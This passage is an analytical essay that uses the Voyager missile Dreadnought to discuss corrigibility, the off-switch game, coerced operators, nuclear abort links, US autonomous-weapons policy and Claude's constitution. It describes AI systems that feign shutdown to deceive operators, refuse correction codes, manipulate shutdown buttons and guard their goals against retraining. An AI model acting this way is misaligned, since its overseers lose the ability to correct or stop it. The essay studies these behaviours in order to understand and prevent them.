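Dreadnought was wrong about Torres, but its suspicion wasn't foolish, and another operator who pleads with a missile might really be a hostage. The designers of such a weapon have to decide beforehand what it should do when it can't tell whether its operator is being coerced.

### Three possible rules

Dreadnought's rule is to keep following the last order it trusts. Torres gave that order when nobody was forcing her, so captors can't change it by coercing her later. The rule fails when the order was a mistake or the facts have changed, which is when an operator most needs the machine to listen. Following the rule would have killed about two million people on Rakosa V.

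The missile could instead obey whoever holds the codes. This would have saved Rakosa V, since Torres's codes still worked on her first visit. The United States uses a similar system for nuclear launch orders. According to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, the president reads a response from a laminated card, and the Pentagon takes a match as proof that the order comes from the president or the next surviving person in the chain of command. But the response would also match if someone were forcing the president to give the order. If the Cardassians really had caught Torres, they could have used her codes to send the missile to a Maquis settlement.

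A third rule is to stop and do nothing. For a missile in empty space this seems to risk little, because the worst result is that a fuel depot survives. But an enemy could then stop the missile without the codes, by making it suspicious. Stopping can also be dangerous. An autopilot that doubts its pilot can't safely switch itself off in midair, and an interceptor that stops lets the incoming missile through.

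Designers can mix these rules, for example by accepting weaker proof for an order to stop than for an order to attack. The Arms Control Association notes that the US Air Force requires safeguards in its nuclear software that make a launch far easier to inhibit than to enable. That seems right for Dreadnought too, since wrongly attacking would do more harm than wrongly stopping, but it doesn't settle how much suspicion would justify ignoring a plea to stop.

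### Corrigibility

AI researchers usually start with *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), which defines a system as corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention. So the creators decide what counts as a correction, even if the machine thinks they are making a mistake.

Their definition has four parts. The machine must at least tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably help. It must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them. And it must preserve the programmers' ability to correct it, including when it builds or becomes a new system. Dreadnought fails badly. It deceives Torres by feigning shutdown, then stops accepting the codes that would have let her correct it.

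Soares and colleagues argue that a machine pursuing almost any goal has a reason to protect that goal, because a later version with a different goal would do less to achieve the current one. The machine need not be malicious, and it has this reason even if it knows that its programmers meant to give it a different goal.

*Corrigibility* (2015) studies a small version of the problem, an agent with a shutdown button. The agent should meet five conditions: it shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't prevent the press, doesn't cause the press, makes sure anything it builds obeys the button too, and otherwise does its normal job. Suppose it earns points for doing the job and a fixed number for shutting down after a press. If shutting down earns too little, the agent gains by keeping people away from the button. If it earns too much, the agent gains by getting them to press it, perhaps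 by deliberately doing something alarming. In simple cases, the researchers could balance the points so that the agent was indifferent to the button, but they knew of no design that met all five conditions. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) still found little progress on defining goals that were both useful and corrigible.

A definition based on the creators' wishes also assumes that the machine knows who they are and that they are speaking freely. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) defines a corrigible agent as one that won't resist "attempts by authorized parties" to change its goals. Dreadnought could accept that definition and still refuse Torres, because it thinks she is a hostage and therefore not an authorized party.

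### The off-switch game

A machine might also accept correction because it expects to do better that way. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this with a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait, so that the human can switch it off.

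If the human is rational and blocks the plan exactly when it would harm her, the robot loses nothing by waiting for her decision. If U is the plan's value to her, acting at once is worth the average of U, and waiting is worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by zero. The second average can't be lower than the first, or lower than zero, which is the value of switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is strictly the best choice whenever the robot thinks the plan could turn out either good or bad.

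The game is mainly about a robot that is unsure of the human's preferences, while Dreadnought is wrong about which planet it is approaching. But the researchers note in a footnote that a robot that knows those preferences perfectly may still lack a key fact and choose something the human knows to be disastrous, which is very close to Torres's problem.

Suppose that striking the right target is worth +10 and striking the wrong one −1,000, and that the missile is 99.5% sure it has the right one. The expected value of acting alone is 0.995 × 10 − 0.005 × 1,000, or 4.95. If Torres would reliably veto a wrong strike and allow a right one, the expected value of letting her decide is 0.995 × 10, or 9.95. Her veto adds 5 points even though there is only a 0.5% chance that it will be needed.

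The argument holds only if the human is more likely to veto a bad strike than a good one. If the human presses the switch at random, the robot learns nothing from it and has no reason to allow it. The researchers give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which shouldn't give the child an off switch. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human irrationality, and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

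### When the operator may be a hostage

A hostage is rational, but if her captors make her veto every strike, the missile learns no more from her veto than it would from the toddler's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention physical coercion only as one complication of the real situations their game represents. The calculation below, which adds coercion to the game, is not theirs.

If the Cardassians have Torres, she vetoes the strike whatever the target is, and the missile gets nothing. If the chance of this is c, letting her decide is worth (1 − c) × 9.95. This falls below 4.95, the value of acting alone, once c passes about 50%. The table also shows what the missile should believe after she vetoes the strike.

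| Chance of coercion before she speaks | Value of letting her decide | Value of acting alone | Chance of coercion after a veto | Chance of a wrong target after a veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9.95 | 4.95 | none | certain |
| 1% | 9.85 | 4.95 | 67% | 33% |
| 10% | 8.96 | 4.95 | 96% | 4.8% |
| 50% | 4.98 | 4.95 | 99.5% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 3.98 | 4.95 | 99.7% | 0.8% |

In the 10% row, Dreadnought would be 96% sure after hearing the veto that Torres was a hostage, and it should still stop. It would have a 4.8% chance of hitting the wrong planet, which is much too high when that mistake means a loss of 1,000. Going ahead would be worth about −38. So when Dreadnought tells Torres that she is probably being coerced, it may have the probability right and still have no good reason to attack.

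With these values, the missile should go ahead only if the odds are better than 100 to 1 that the target is right. Torres's Delta Quadrant story isn't enough to stop it, because the invented odds used earlier were 10,000 to 1 against her. Her simpler claim, that this is the wrong planet, is enough, since those odds were slightly in her favor and the missile should stop even if they were 50 to 1 against her.

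The calculation assumes that the Cardassians are equally likely to coerce Torres whether or not the target is right, but they have far more reason to coerce her when the missile is heading for their depot. The assumption hardly matters here because the missile is almost sure of its target to begin with. If they coerced her only when the target was right, the threshold would fall from 50.3% to 50.0%. The assumption would matter more for a missile with serious doubts about where it was.

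The missile's initial confidence matters much more. If it thinks there is only a 1 in a million chance that the target is wrong, a 1 in 10,000 chance of coercion is enough to make acting alone look better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent overconfident about the value of its actions will be difficult to correct, while one with too little confidence won't get much done. Dreadnought is overconfident in this sense because it treats the chance that it is in the Delta Quadrant as negligible.

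Soares and colleagues argued that making a machine uncertain about its goals wouldn't be enough, because its programmers can also make a mistake in how it is supposed to resolve that uncertainty. They imagine a machine told to maximize people's internal satisfaction, whose programmers expect to correct it by saying that they are dissatisfied. It might instead study which drugs satisfy people most and resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. Torres's 37 security breaches caused a similar problem by determining whose corrections the missile would ignore, including her own.

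The calculation also assumes a fixed chance of coercion, but that chance would depend partly on the rule. If the Cardassians knew that Dreadnought would stop whenever Torres asked, they would have a much better reason to kidnap her.

### Abort links on nuclear missiles

The US military faced a version of this problem with real missiles. Test missiles usually carry explosives that a safety officer can set off by radio if the missile strays off course. Strategic Air Command, which ran the country's land-based nuclear missiles, refused to put the same device on operational ones. *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, a blog post by the company Amida, quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who explains that the command feared the Soviets might find a way to blow up all the missiles in midflight.

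In *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, the physicist Sherman Frankel (1990) thought designers could meet this objection. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had promised in 1971 to make every effort to disarm or destroy a missile launched by accident, yet US nuclear missiles could not be disarmed or destroyed by remote control. He proposed a link that would destroy the missile on receiving a secret 32-bit number, one of about four billion possibilities. If the missile accepted only 100 attempts, an enemy guessing at random would have a chance of about 1 in 43 million.

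He worried more about someone stealing a number than guessing it. He suggested changing the numbers regularly and splitting each one between several centers, but admitted that nothing could eliminate the risk of espionage. So he added a second number, a "disable code", that would permanently switch off the destruct link. Once a country's leaders had confirmed that a launch was legitimate and decided not to go back on it, they could send the disable code, making any stolen destruct code useless.

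A missile that has received the disable code no longer responds to abort commands, like Dreadnought, though its owners decide when to send the code. If they then discovered a navigation fault, they could not abort the flight. Frankel was mainly concerned with unauthorized launches, and his plan handles those clearly better than Torres's arrangements do. He wanted the power to abort to belong to the people entitled to order a launch. In Torres's Maquis cell that would presumably have been Chakotay, but she launched the missile without telling him, and he had no code of his own.

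Frankel also anticipated something like the feigned shutdown. Disarming the warhead by radio would be the cheapest method, but the country in the missile's path could not know that it had worked, and might retaliate. Even a conventional explosion could be staged to leave the warhead intact. He therefore considered setting off the warhead at very low power, far above the Earth, where satellites could detect the X-rays. Voyager's crew had to rely on Dreadnought's assurance and the fact that it had stopped.

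Retired submarine commanders told Frankel they were extremely uncomfortable with the idea, mainly because it would make their weapons more complicated and less reliable. Frankel also acknowledged that leaders who could call a missile back might be more willing to launch one as a bluff, though he doubted it. Still, Cole (2001) reports that former senator Sam Nunn wanted the United States, Russia and other countries to install self-destruct devices as cheaper and more effective protection against accidental launches than missile defense.

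The case for a link seems stronger for Dreadnought than for a nuclear arsenal. Strategic Air Command feared losing all its missiles at once, and with them its ability to deter an attack, while Torres risked losing one missile and the chance to destroy one fuel depot.

### What US policy requires

US policy on autonomous weapons requires both protection from tampering and a way to switch the weapon off. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also covers guided munitions that can select targets automatically. Weapons it covers must complete their attacks within a time and area consistent with their commanders' and operators' intentions. If they can't, they must break off the attack or get further input from an operator before continuing. Trained operators must have clear procedures for activating and deactivating the weapons' functions, and the military must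 be able to disengage or deactivate any deployed system that shows unintended behavior.

Dreadnought thought it was in the right place, so a limit on area wouldn't have stopped it. A limit on time might have, because it had been missing since before Voyager's own abduction, although it told Torres it was on schedule. The directive also requires senior officials to review a modified weapon again when its algorithms or intended targets differ substantially from those already approved, and Torres changed both in secret.

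The same directive calls for anti-tamper mechanisms suited to the harm unauthorized interference could do. These requirements conflict when a trained operator uses the right procedure but the weapon detects signs that someone is forcing her. The directive's clauses on deactivation don't specify which requirement takes priority. The wording may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and annual reviews after that.

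### What AI companies ask of their models

The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its AI model, Claude, to behave. Under this document, if Claude has strong evidence that its chain of command has been compromised, for instance because someone has stolen the model, it should withdraw its help and become passive. Even so, it shouldn't deceive anyone, sabotage anything, or resist retraining or shutdown.

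This is close to the rule of stopping and doing nothing, but the machine also lets people switch it off even if it distrusts them. A Dreadnought built this way could have told Torres that it thought she was a hostage, and then stood down. The drawback is that the model wouldn't resist thieves who tried to shut it down or retrain it. Anthropic seems to prefer that to a model that resists whenever it concludes that its operators are illegitimate, since that conclusion could be wrong, as Dreadnought's was. The rule would need more detail for a weapon in flight, because a missile that stopped taking orders could still coast into a city.

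A written rule doesn't guarantee that a machine will follow it, either. Anthropic concedes in *Claude's new constitution*, its post announcing the document, that Claude's outputs might not always adhere to it.

A model might also have its own view of how its successors should turn out. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions*, a LessWrong forum post, describes evidence that models sometimes act with later versions in mind and that some call those versions their future selves.

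A model that thought this way could try to protect goals that it believed its developers wanted. It would partly resemble Dreadnought, since both would be acting on what they took to be their makers' wishes. But Dreadnought defends Torres's old orders even after she tells it directly that she doesn't want this attack. A model that had heard no such objection from its developers would be much less alarming. If it had misunderstood them, though, it would be protecting a mistaken goal from training, which is one of the main ways developers correct a model.
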